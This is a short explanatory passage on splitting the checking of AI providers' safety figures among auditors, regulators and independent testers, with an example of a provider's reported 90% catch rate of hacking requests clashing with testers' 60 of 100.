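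Auditors should check the routine figures, since they can see the logs and repeat the calculations. Regulators should receive the most dangerous figures and have the power to demand improvements. Independent testers are still necessary because they can find problems that don't appear in the provider's records. If a provider reported catching 90% of hacking requests but testers found that it caught only 60 of their 100, the auditor would have good reason to recheck how the provider chose its sample, though the testers' requests might just have been unusually difficult.
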